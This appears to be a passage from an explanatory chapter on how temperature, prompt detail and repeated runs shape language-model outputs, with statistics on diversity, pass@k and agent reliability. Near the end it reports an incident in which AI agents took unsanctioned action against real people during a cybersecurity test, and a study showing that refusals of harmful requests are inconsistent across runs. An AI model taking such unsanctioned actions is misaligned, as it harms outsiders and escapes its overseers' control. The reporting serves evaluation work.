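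In some studies, people rate the novelty of outputs. Others use an embedding model, a program that turns each text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is close to 1 for nearly identical texts and close to 0 for unrelated ones, so a diverse set of outputs has a low average similarity. A third method sorts outputs by their main idea and calculates an effective number of ideas, exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i), where p_i is the share of outputs with idea i. Ten equally common ideas give an effective number of 10, but if one idea accounts for 91% of the outputs and the other nine for 1% each, the effective number is 1.6.

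In most experiments, raising a language model's temperature, often called its creativity setting, makes outputs only slightly more novel or diverse. Asking for several different answers at once usually has a larger effect. Randomness is most useful when somebody can make many attempts and reliably pick out the good ones.

### One prompt at seven temperatures

Peeperkorn and colleagues tested the popular claim on Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open model, with the single prompt "Write a story." They used seven temperatures from 0.001 to 2, set top-k to 50, and took the story from greedy decoding as a reference. Thirty-six people, most with little experience of writing or reviewing fiction, each rated five stories from a set of 31 on five-point scales. They compared each story with the reference for novelty and typicality (how closely it followed the usual form of a story). They also rated its cohesion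 (whether the sentences and events fitted together) and coherence (how easy it was to follow).

For each one-unit increase in temperature, the novelty rating rose by 0.31 points and the difficulty of following the story rose by 0.24. Raising the temperature from lowest to highest would therefore add about 0.6 points of novelty and 0.5 points of difficulty. Typicality and cohesion fell slightly, but chance could explain the drops.

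Peeperkorn and colleagues call temperature's link with novelty weak and its link with incoherence moderate. They base these labels on a statistic that also reflects differences between raters. That statistic is almost as high for typicality as for novelty, even though temperature had no significant effect on typicality. The slopes are a better guide. They suggest that higher temperature raised novelty about as much as it lowered coherence. Both estimates are uncertain, since the raters agreed only loosely about novelty and the effect on coherence was barely statistically significant.

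The group also used software to compare 100 stories at each temperature with the reference. Similarity fell slightly as temperature rose, but the ranges overlapped heavily. The model produced unusual stories sooner at high temperatures, but it could also produce them at lower ones.

Later experiments with other models also found small effects. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), 990 ideas from GPT-4o fell into 22 categories at temperature 1.0 and 23 at 1.5, and people's ideas were still more diverse. At 2.0 the text was often too garbled to sort. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's product ideas were about as similar to one another at 0.5 as at 0, with a modest difference at 1.0.

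Training can increase the diversity of a model's stories more than raising the temperature does. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) compares the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B with a version trained to write varied stories. The retrained model's stories were more diverse at temperature 0.8 than the ordinary model's were at 1.2. Raising the temperature increased the variety of names, style and tone slightly but hardly changed the mix of genres.

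### How similar the answers are

Models tend to give similar answers to open-ended requests even when the settings allow a lot of randomness. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 such requests from real conversations and had each of 25 models answer every request 50 times, at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.9. For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the average similarity between answers was above 0.8. At temperature 2.0 with min-p truncation, 61.2% of pairs of answers still scored above 0.8.

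Different models also gave similar responses, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for the motto of a self-help page, two of Alibaba's Qwen models gave exactly the same one, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." This limits the benefit of asking several models to get different ideas.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that these scores exaggerate the problem. Jiang and colleagues compared them with scores for answers to different requests, which are only 0.1 to 0.2. But two answers to the same request share a topic, a format and some vocabulary even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues paired answers from the original study that expressed different ideas in reply to the same request, and found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and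 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the sameness is real. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* accepts that the scores of 0.1 to 0.2 show only the scale and are not a matched baseline.

Sorting answers by idea avoids this difficulty. Jiang and colleagues reported that answers to a request for a metaphor about time formed two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label 2,150 of the original answers, from 43 models, by what each compared time to. A river appeared in 90.2% of them and weaving in only 3.3%, while the rest used many rarer comparisons. The answers were therefore even more concentrated on one idea than the two clusters suggested, although the models sometimes produced others.

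Time may also be an extreme case, since answers about it were among the least diverse across the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may reflect what people write. Human answers to the same request would settle this, but when Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online, they suspected that most of the submissions came from language models.

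### Why a higher temperature doesn't restore variety

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the sameness to people's tendency to prefer familiar text. Chatbots pick up this preference when developers, having trained a model to predict text, train it further on people's ratings of its answers. In 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct, the raters tended to score the more typical answer as more helpful. An answer counted as more typical if a model without this further training gave it a higher probability.

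Their theory predicts that when several answers are equally good, this preference leads training to raise each answer's original probability to a power γ greater than 1 and rescale the results to sum to 1. Suppose three jokes are equally funny and start with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If γ is 3, they end up with 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05, so the model tells the first joke most of the time.

The formula has the same form as the one for lowering the temperature, but applies to whole answers instead of single tokens. Raising the temperature therefore makes less common jokes more likely, but also makes wrong words more likely within every joke. This may be why the text becomes garbled before the ideas become much more varied.

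### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues propose changing the prompt instead. In verbalized sampling, the user asks for several answers, such as five jokes, and the probability of each. A variant asks only for answers with a probability below 0.10, which pushes the model towards less typical ones. In creative writing, the method gave 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as asking for one answer at a time, and it raised human evaluators' scores by 25.7%.

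The probabilities may add little. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gacha Decoding*, found that a plain request for a list of varied answers often did better than verbalized sampling. They tuned the length of the list and collected up to 512 answers per request, far more than earlier studies, which may explain why their result differs. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also found little difference. On simple questions with many possible answers, GPT-4o reached 94.1% coverage when asked only to generate all the answers, and 92.2% when asked for probabilities too. Llama 8B reached 96.5% and 97.8%, respectively. Both kinds of prompt produce a list, so the model can take its earlier answers into account and avoid repeating them.

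Asking for originality in a single answer has a less certain effect. Schaeffer and colleagues told 15 models to write as a poet who avoids clichés. The answers became more varied by embedding measures, and the most common idea made up a smaller share of them. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Geng and colleagues moved the random choice outside the model. The model first names the decisions that will shape the answer, such as a story's setting and narrator. It then lists options for the first decision, and a random-number generator picks one. The model takes that choice into account when it lists options for the next decision, and writes the answer after all the choices are made. Four decisions with eight options each allow 4,096 plans.

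They tested the method on Claude Opus 4.8 with 256 answers to each open-ended chat request, and counted only answers with at least 95% of the usual quality. The method produced 7.1 times the diversity of ordinary sampling. About 55 of its answers were as varied as 256 from list prompts. When asked for a horror story set in a Singapore apartment, Claude wrote several in the second person with this method, but only third-person stories with every other method.

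The gains persisted under greedy decoding, so they did not depend on randomness in choosing tokens. This matters to users of models like Opus 4.8, who can't change the temperature when reasoning mode is on. However, the comparison counts finished answers, each of which takes several extra calls to the model, so it overstates the cost savings. Software also judged both quality and diversity in the chat tests, and human readers might value the extra variety less.

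### Ten attempts at the same code

Code is easier to evaluate than stories because tests can show whether it works. In *Studying How Configurations Impact Code Generation in LLMs*, Donato, Mariani and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to write 548 Java methods, which are self-contained pieces of a program. Each prompt included the method's name and inputs, a description and the surrounding code. They generated each method ten times at each of four temperatures and ran the original developers' tests on the results.

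The share of single answers that passed the tests barely changed with temperature, ranging from 36.4% at temperature 0 to 37.7% at 2.0. But at 1.2 and 2.0, GPT-4o solved more of the methods at least once in ten attempts, including nearly all those it solved at 0 or 0.8. For a method that had to check whether the rows of a table differ in length, GPT-4o failed all ten times at temperature 0, with several of the same mistakes recurring. Higher temperatures produced a working version, so randomness helped the model avoid a learned error in this case.

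The usual measure for repeated attempts is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, this is 1 − (1 − p)^k, the same sum that earlier gave the chance of at least one failure. Researchers don't know p, so they make n attempts, count the c successes, and calculate the chance that a random group of k contains at least one of them:

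pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. If 2 of 10 attempts succeed, there are 120 possible groups of three, and 56 of them contain no success. Pass@3 is therefore 1 − 56/120, or 53%.

The best temperature depends on k. Suppose a model faces one easy task and one hard task, with these chances of success:

| | Easy task | Hard task | Average |
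|---|---|---|---|
| Low temperature, 1 attempt | 95% | 1% | 48% |
| High temperature, 1 attempt | 70% | 10% | 40% |
| Low temperature, 10 attempts | 100% | 10% | 55% |
| High temperature, 10 attempts | 100% | 65% | 83% |

With one attempt, the low temperature is better because it rarely fails the easy task. With ten attempts, the model solves the easy task at either temperature, so only the hard task affects which temperature is better. In this example, the high temperature already does better with two attempts.

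Hassan, Salvador and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for IT Automation Tasks*, found the same pattern on 126 jobs such as configuring servers. They ran each script from 14 small open models in an isolated environment and checked whether it had the intended effect. The lowest temperature, 0.2, worked best for one attempt, and temperatures of 0.6 to 0.8 worked best for ten. Even so, the best model's average success rate rose only from 3.5% with one attempt to 12.0% with ten.

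Sampling a model repeatedly helps only if the answers differ in substance. For mathematical proofs, this means following distinct lines of reasoning, according to *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026). *PRISM* (2026) notes that a model's rare but better answers become harder to find when it keeps returning to the same few approaches.

In the Java study, Donato and colleagues got their best scores with a top-p of 0 at temperature 1.2, where 49.3% of single answers passed. This is hard to reconcile with their other results. A top-p of 0 should leave only the most probable token, so the pass rate should have matched the 36.4% that temperature 0 gave, and repeated attempts should have added little. Instead, the model solved 217 methods at this setting that it solved at no other top-p, and further attempts kept helping. OpenAI's software may have treated 0 as some other value, or the model may have changed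 between the two sets of runs. Developers should test the study's recommendation of a zero top-p before relying on it.

### Mixing temperatures

Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) found in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* that spreading attempts over several temperatures usually adds little once the developer has chosen a single temperature to suit the number of attempts, even though easy and hard tasks may need different temperatures. They tested four open models on programming, mathematics and questions about what characters in a story believe, typically generating 1,500 answers per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures.

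Almost every question followed one of two patterns. When greedy decoding gave the right answer, the success rate fell as the temperature rose. When greedy decoding failed, the success rate rose with temperature to a single peak, then fell. Some questions in the second group were easy and needed only a little randomness to avoid the model's wrong first choice.

The best possible mix of temperatures had an advantage of about 10% over any fixed temperature for at least some numbers of attempts. Most of this advantage disappeared when the single temperature could change with the number of attempts. Spreading attempts evenly over the whole temperature range did slightly worse than a well-chosen single temperature, but it is a reasonable choice for someone who can't test which temperature works best.

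The drawback of mixing temperatures is that each gets fewer attempts. Suppose two questions each have a 20% chance of being solved per attempt at their own best temperature and none at the other's. With ten attempts split evenly between the two temperatures, each question gets five useful attempts and a 67% chance of being solved. If a temperature in between gives both questions a 12% chance per attempt, using it for all ten gives each a 72% chance of being solved. If it gives them only 8% per attempt, that chance falls to 57%, and splitting is better. Orly and colleagues show that, for small probabilities, splitting is better only if the best temperature more than doubles the chance of success at the temperature in between.

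Such large gaps matter less often than the variety of questions suggests. With ten attempts, a model will almost always solve a question it gets right 90% of the time and almost never solve one it gets right once in 100,000 attempts, so the choice of temperature mainly affects questions in between, with success rates of around one in ten. The temperatures that work well for questions of similar difficulty tend to overlap, so one setting can serve most of them.

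### Finding the good candidates

Pass@k counts a set of ten attempts as a success even if nine are wrong. The user benefits only if they can find the correct one. Someone who picks blindly has the same chance of success as with a single attempt, so for them extra randomness only adds errors.

When good candidates are rare, the check has to be accurate, because more sampling doesn't make up for a poor one. Suppose 1 candidate in 100 is good, and a check accepts every good candidate and 5% of the bad ones. Out of 100 candidates, it will accept about six, only one of them good. Out of 1,000, it will accept about sixty, ten of them good, so a user who picks an accepted candidate at random still has about a one-in-six chance of getting a good one.

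Formal proofs have the strictest check, because a program can verify every step. Tests for code are weaker. In the Java study, the tests ran an average of 97.4% of the lines in the original methods. Donato and colleagues still describe code that passes as "plausible" rather than correct, because it may fail on inputs the tests don't cover.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses automatic checks to search for new algorithms. Gemini models propose changes to a program, and other software runs and scores each version. The best versions then go into the prompts for the next round. Google DeepMind used it to find a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method requires. Anyone can confirm the result by working through the algebra, regardless of how many earlier proposals failed.

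Stories and slogans have no equivalent check. A language model can score them, but Jiang and colleagues found that automated judges matched people's ratings less well on answers that divided opinion. Each example in their data had ratings from 25 people, who often disagreed about which of two good answers was better. Selecting stories by a score that predicts the average opinion may exclude an unusual one that some readers would love.

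A person therefore has to choose among the candidates, and reading time limits how many are worth generating. A writer can compare thirty one-line premises in a few minutes, but reading thirty full drafts could take a day. Asking for a list of premises and developing the best one is usually a better use of time than raising the temperature and reading whole stories.

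## Short and detailed prompts

The prompt can change which token a model ranks first, which temperature can't do. The model scores each token using all the text so far, including the prompt, so an added phrase can alter every probability that follows and make the right token the most probable.

### One request written two ways

A shopkeeper who asks a chatbot to "write something about our new opening hours" could get an email, a social media post or a memo to staff, in 30 words or 300. The prompt doesn't give the hours, so the model has to leave a blank or make them up.

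Now suppose the request is "Write a notice for the shop door, in at most 40 words, telling customers that from 1 March we open from 9 to 6, Monday to Saturday." This rules out the email, the memo, the long version and any other hours. It still allows many notices, some cheerful and some plain, with or without a line about Sundays.

Suppose the model responds to the first request with a notice 30% of the time, addresses customers 90% of the time and stays within 40 words 10% of the time. If these are independent, only 2.7% of answers meet all three requirements. If the prompt states the requirements and the model follows each one 98% of the time, 94% of answers meet all three. In practice the requirements aren't independent, since notices tend to be short, but the gap between the two prompts would still be large.

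The model fills in each omitted detail with a default learned in training. If its most probable answer to the first request is an email, greedy decoding produces an email every time. A low temperature therefore makes an incomplete request fail more consistently when the default is not what the user wanted.

### Requirements that nobody stated

This problem, called prompt underspecification, occurs when a prompt leaves out requirements that the user has. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often models meet such requirements anyway. For each of three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products), they collected 20 plausible requirements, such as warning travellers about the weather, and built prompts that each stated ten of them. Automatic checkers, which agreed with people about 96% of the time, judged whether the answers met each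 requirement, stated or not.

Leaving a requirement out of the prompt lowered compliance with it by 22.6% on average. But in 41.1% of cases, the models met the unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. This share was highest for format requirements (70.7%), such as opening with a summary, and only 22.9% for requirements that apply only in some situations, such as a reminder about visas. Developers also easily overlook these situational requirements, because a test about a domestic trip won't reveal that the visa reminder is missing.

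Chatbots sometimes hedge, refuse or ask for clarification instead of guessing, according to earlier research cited in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025). However, studies cited by Yang and colleagues found that chatbots often fail to notice that a request is ambiguous.

Models' default behavior is also unstable. Compliance with unstated requirements varied more than twice as much from prompt to prompt as compliance with stated ones. After model updates, compliance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost double the share for stated ones. Between the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o, answers became 48% less likely to be easy to skim. A developer who relied on that default could have seen the product get worse without changing the prompt.

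### Why stating everything can backfire

Models follow long lists of requirements less well than short ones. When a prompt stated a single requirement, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B met it 98.7% of the time on average. With 19 requirements, average compliance fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama. If GPT-4o met each of the 19 independently 85% of the time, only about 5% of its answers would meet them all.

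Some of the requirements conflicted, but compliance with others fell for no obvious reason. GPT-4o's compliance with an instruction to use analogies and examples fell by 81.3%. Yang and colleagues conclude that the models have a limited ability to follow many instructions at once. They tested models from 2024, so newer ones may be able to follow longer lists of instructions.

They then wrote a program that searches for the best combination of requirements to state in the prompt, while still scoring answers on all 20. On Llama, it raised compliance by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by more than 40%. It dropped format requirements most often, presumably because the model met many of them by default. A second program, which kept most of the requirements but merged and reordered them, raised compliance by 5.8%.

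The shorter prompts rely on the defaults of one version of one model, so Yang and colleagues recommend testing the full set of requirements, including the unstated ones, after every change to the prompt or model.

### The "AI Uncertainty Principle"

*Modeling the Chaotic Semantic States of Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Liu, McIntosh and colleagues, 2025) examined variability instead of compliance. Tong Liu, of Massey University in New Zealand, and his co-authors wrote 104 prompts and ran each one 20 times on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Sonnet, at a temperature of 0.7. Their main measure was entropy, which is higher when an output is harder to predict.

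| Change to the prompt | Result |
|---|---|
| Vague to specific ("Describe a place" to "Describe the Eiffel Tower") | Entropy fell from 8.74 to 8.09 |
| Formal to informal tone | Entropy fell from 7.16 to 6.75 |
| Descriptive to concise style | Variance in text length fell from 127.1 to 8.7 |
| Synonyms for some words | Accuracy fell by 3.7% |
| Irrelevant details added | Accuracy fell by 25%, and entropy rose by 0.57 |

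The direction of the first result is plausible, but the entropy measure is doubtful. Each condition pooled 60 answers, and the entropy of 60 whole answers can't exceed log₂ 60, or 5.9 bits. Figures above 8 bits must be the entropy of smaller units, probably words. A long answer with a rich vocabulary would then have high entropy even if the model repeated it exactly on every run.

Liu and colleagues also tested complexity by adding clauses. The simplest prompt asked for a definition of gravity, and the most complex also asked about planetary motion, general relativity and astrophysics. They report a U-shaped curve in which entropy fell until about the third of five levels and then rose. Their published equation gives a different picture:

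entropy = 8.05 − 0.81C + 0.43C²

Here C is the prompt's level of complexity. The equation has its minimum at C = 0.94, below the simplest prompt, so entropy should rise with each increase in complexity. Unless C was rescaled, the equation and the reported turning point can't both be right. Most of the added clauses also asked for another topic, which widens a request instead of narrowing it.

The paper's name for its theory comes from quantum physics, in which no particle can have both an exact position and an exact momentum. Liu and colleagues propose a similar rule for generative models:

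ΔS · ΔO ≥ ħ_AI / 2

ΔS is the uncertainty in the model's internal state before the prompt, ΔO is the variability of its output, and ħ_AI is a constant that the paper estimates from its data. The paper claims that reducing either ΔS or ΔO necessarily increases the other, yet it interprets its first experiment as showing that specific prompts reduce both.

The way they estimate the constant also prevents a real test of the rule. They fit ħ_AI / 2 by least squares to the measured products of ΔS and ΔO, which always gives the average product. If the products were 2, 4 and 6, it would be 4, and the first product would already break the rule. An appendix instead sets the bound at the lowest product observed, so no measured product can break the rule.

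Liu and colleagues call the comparison purely conceptual and don't claim that language models have quantum properties. The comparison makes no testable claim beyond the ordinary one that specific prompts produce less varied answers. A real test would measure ΔS inside the model instead of estimating it from outputs, set the constant using one group of prompts, and then check the rule on another.

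### When the added detail is wrong

Irrelevant details in a prompt reduce accuracy. One prompt asked for the causes of the American Civil War "considering" the French Revolution and the steam engine, and models often worked such details into their explanations, partly because they were instructed to consider them. Adding a detail to a prompt makes a model more likely to write about it, even if it is irrelevant.

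Models also invent software packages. In *Importing Phantoms*, Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 91 differently worded coding requests in each of three programming languages, five times each. They say in the abstract that a request's specificity affects how often models invent packages, but they don't compare vague requests with specific ones in their results.

The closest evidence comes from requests that named a fictional package. These led to invented packages nearly twice as often as ordinary requests did, although Krishna and colleagues caution that they made far fewer requests of this kind. They advise programmers to name the packages they want, but this helps only if the programmer already knows that the package exists.

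### Typos, spacing and paraphrases

Wording can affect accuracy even when it adds no information. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice tests without changing the right answers. They introduced typos and split or merged words, padded the prompt with characters such as quotation marks and blank lines, added context such as a persona, and paraphrased the questions. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy four of the models lost under the worst change of each kind, averaged over the tests.

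| Model | Typos and word changes | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

These figures exaggerate the effect of a typical change because they show the worst result of several. Each prompt also ran only once, so some of the losses may be bad luck. For the same reason, Romanou and colleagues treat their estimate that wording accounts for up to half of the variance in a model's results as an upper limit. The paraphrases may instead understate the effect, because GPT-4o wrote them and may have tidied the questions in ways that a hurried user wouldn't.

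Messing (2026) found in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that prompt wording had a much smaller effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts, and wording explained 2.7% of the variance in the estimated average score.

The two findings are compatible because Messing varied the instructions around the questions, not the questions, and because an average hides changes that cancel out. A company comparing models may be able to ignore small differences in instructions, but a customer with one question can't assume that its wording won't matter.

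### Rewording compared with resampling

*The Dice Roll Method* (2026) points out that repeating a single prompt can't show how much its wording matters. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* reports an experiment that measured variation from both wording and random sampling. Four models answered about 400 questions, each in seven equivalent wordings, with five samples per wording at a temperature of 0.7.

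On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, two of Qwen-3 8B's answers to the same wording of a question differed in correctness 6.6% of the time, compared with 17.2% for answers to different wordings. The second figure also includes variation from sampling, so rewording added about 11 percentage points. Correctness varied more across wordings than across repeated samples in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test. In the twelfth, the model got only about 1% of the questions right, so correctness could vary little.

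Greedy decoding (temperature zero) left most of the variation between wordings in place. Repeated greedy runs of the same wording differed in correctness in at most 4.9% of cases, while different wordings differed in up to 16.4%. Setting the temperature to zero therefore gives little protection to a service whose customers phrase the same question differently.

Asking a question once in each of five wordings, instead of five times in one wording, raised the chance of at least one right answer by 1.1 to 9.7 percentage points, but lowered the chance that all five were right by 0.5 to 11.3 points. Someone who can check the answers should therefore rephrase a failed question before repeating it. An operator who tests only one wording will overestimate how reliable the service is.

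In the main experiment, which tested more than 20 models under greedy decoding, the median model's outcome depended on the wording for 55% of TruthfulQA questions and 37% of MMLU questions. Reasoning did not reliably reduce this dependence. Turning it on in six Qwen3 models lowered average MMLU accuracy by 3.0 points and the share of questions they got right in every wording by 10.9 points. On school mathematics, reasoning raised that share by more than it raised accuracy.

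### Detail and the variety of ideas

If detail in a prompt narrows the output, it might also make the model less inventive. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, running each of ten prompts 100 times per model. Software rated the originality of every idea from 1 to 5. The table shows how much of the variance came from each main source. Most of the rest came from models reacting differently to the same prompt.

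| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Repeated runs | 10.6% | 33.7% |

The prompt mattered more than sampling for originality, but much less for the number of ideas. Its large share in the first column depends on the prompts that Haase and colleagues chose, several of which used different strategies. Prompts that told the model it was the most creative person on the planet, to think across fields such as art and survival, or to avoid generic ideas each raised originality. Synonyms, typos and a change in the order of information made no significant difference.

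Describing the kind of idea wanted in more detail did not make the ideas more ordinary. But when the prompt banned titles and colons, the share of ideas that appeared only once in the whole collection fell by 5.9 percentage points, and more than 100 exact duplicates of common ideas appeared, such as building a miniature greenhouse. Because the count compares wording, two greenhouse ideas with different titles count as unique until the ban removes the titles, so the loss of distinct ideas may be smaller than the figure suggests.

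One prompt included an example, using the bottle to store and dispense yarn, and this did not significantly change originality either. Examples might still reduce variety, because the score measures how unusual each idea is, not how much the ideas differ from one another. A model could follow the example's theme in every answer and keep the same average originality score. The study also used only one object, so the effects may differ for other tasks.

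For someone collecting ideas, it is safer to describe what would make an idea useful and name the obvious ideas to avoid. Layout rules can go in a second prompt that tidies up the ideas worth keeping.

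## Running the same test many times

A single test can miss a failure that happens only occasionally. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed such a failure in AI agents, language models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps. AISI's *Incident Report* identifies 10 runs out of 122 (8.2%) in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a cybersecurity test. It found no resulting harm.

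At that rate, one run misses the behaviour 92% of the time, and ten runs still miss it 43% of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, a tester needs enough runs to bring the chance of missing it every time down to 5%:

(1 − 0.082)^n = 0.05

The answer is about 35 runs, but the 8.2% is an average over seven models that behaved very differently from one another. Nine of the ten runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, and only one involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

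| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Rate | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 104 |
| The other five | 44 | 0 | unknown | unknown |

The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is very uncertain, because one event in 35 runs is consistent with a true rate anywhere from below 0.1% to about 15%. The runs were also not fully independent, since some agents found and used what an earlier agent had left online. Dependence like this makes failures cluster, so a tester may need more runs than the formula gives. The rates don't apply to ordinary use, because AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the vendors' safety filters, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task look impossible.

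### What a clean result allows

The 44 clean runs don't show that the other five models never behave this way. If a model fails at rate p, it passes n runs in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean result leaves plausible. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small p the answer is close to

p = 3 / n

For 44 runs this is about 7%. That limit applies to the five models as a group. Each had only about nine runs on average, and nine clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28%. (The approximation would give 33%, because it works poorly for so few runs.)

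If a test runs 100 times without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3%, or 300 failures a day for a service that handles 10,000 of these requests. A tester needs about 3,000 runs without a failure to show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. If all the runs repeat one prompt, the result applies only to that prompt. If each run uses a request drawn at random from real traffic, the result applies to the average failure rate across the service, although a few requests could still fail every time.

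### Refusals that change from run to run

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and they commonly test this by sending each request once. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how much this kind of test can miss. He gave 876 harmful requests from two standard collections to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each of the 70,080 responses as a refusal, partial help or full compliance.

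The label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of requests, depending on the model. With the temperature fixed, an average of 7.8% of requests changed label between seeds under greedy decoding, and 19.4% did at temperature 1. Some of these changes were between refusing and giving heavily qualified help. When Larsen counted partial help as a refusal, the average over all 20 runs fell from 24.9% to 11.4%.

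The judge also added some variation. For 154 requests, Qwen 2.5 produced the same text with all five seeds under greedy decoding, but in nine of those cases the judge gave the identical texts different labels. Anyone who uses a model to grade repeated runs can check for this by having it grade the same response several times.

In a closer analysis of Llama 3.1 8B, the changes were concentrated in certain subjects. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of the 20 responses had the same label. 89% of requests about copyrighted material were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. He suggests that training gives the model clear guidance on self-harm but not on whether reproducing copyrighted text counts as harm.

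To decide how many samples a test needs, he calculated how often a smaller sample of Llama's responses gave the same label as the majority of all five seeds:

| Temperature | One sample per request | Three samples per request |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| 0.3 | 95.1% | 97.4% |
| 0.7 | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| 1.0 | 90.3% | 94.8% |

He recommends one sample under greedy decoding, three at low temperatures, more at higher ones, and ten if the test mixes temperatures. But in his conclusion, he recommends at least three in every case.

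These numbers are enough to find a model's usual response, but that may be the wrong thing to measure in a safety test. Under majority labeling, a model that complies with a harmful request in 2 of 20 runs counts as refusing it. If a model complies 10% of the time, three samples have only a 27% chance of including a compliant response, and it takes 29 samples to raise that chance to 95%. Larger models may also behave differently from the four that Larsen tested.

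### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A user who gets a refusal can ask again, so refusals protect people only if the model refuses every time. The same is true of an agent that handles bookings or refunds, since each customer needs it to work. The measure for such cases is all-k success, the chance that every one of k attempts succeeds, which researchers write as pass^k. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, it is

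all-k success = p^k

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has only a 43% chance of succeeding in all of eight independent runs (all-k success, with k = 8). Its chance of succeeding at least once in those eight runs, called pass@8, is 99.999999%. Pass@k suits a programmer who can test eight versions and keep one that works, while all-k success suits an operator whose eight customers each get one attempt.

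According to *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026), a large gap between single-attempt success and pass@k shows that the model can produce solutions that it doesn't produce consistently. Further training might make those solutions more frequent, but the gap doesn't show by how much.

All-k success also shows whether failures are spread across tasks or concentrated in a few. Suppose an agent averages 90% over ten tasks. If it succeeds 90% of the time on each, its all-8 success is 43%. If it always succeeds on nine tasks and always fails on the tenth, its all-8 success is 90%, and the operator can stop giving it the tenth task. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore separates the tasks an agent solves in every run from those it solves in some runs or none.

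Estimating the measure takes many trials. The usual method takes the n trials of a task, of which c succeeded, and calculates the share of possible groups of k in which every trial succeeded:

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

*AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 trials. There are 45 ways to choose eight trials from ten, and only one contains no failure, so the estimated chance of eight successes in a row is 2.2%, which *AgentWorld* presents as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. But an agent with a true success rate of 80% would satisfy eight users in a row 17% of the time. The method is right on average over many sets of trials, but one set of ten can give only 0%, 2.2%, 20% or 100%. Estimating this chance reliably for a single task takes far more than ten trials.

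Some current agents fail in the same place each time. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave agents three attempts at each of its multi-stage analytical tasks. On the "divert" tasks, 11 of 13 agents had no task on which they got every decision right in all three attempts, and the best agent did so on 11.1% of tasks. The failures recurred, so repeating a task helped little. On the "stop" tasks, GPT-6 Astra had equal all-3 and pass@3 scores, so it solved each task either in all three attempts or in none.

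### Accuracy has risen faster than consistency

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents become more consistent as they become more capable. It compared 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents did 26 airline customer-service tasks from the τ-bench test and 165 GAIA tasks, which require web browsing, handling files and several steps of reasoning. Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero if the model allowed it.

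Their measure of outcome consistency averages (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of the five runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times.

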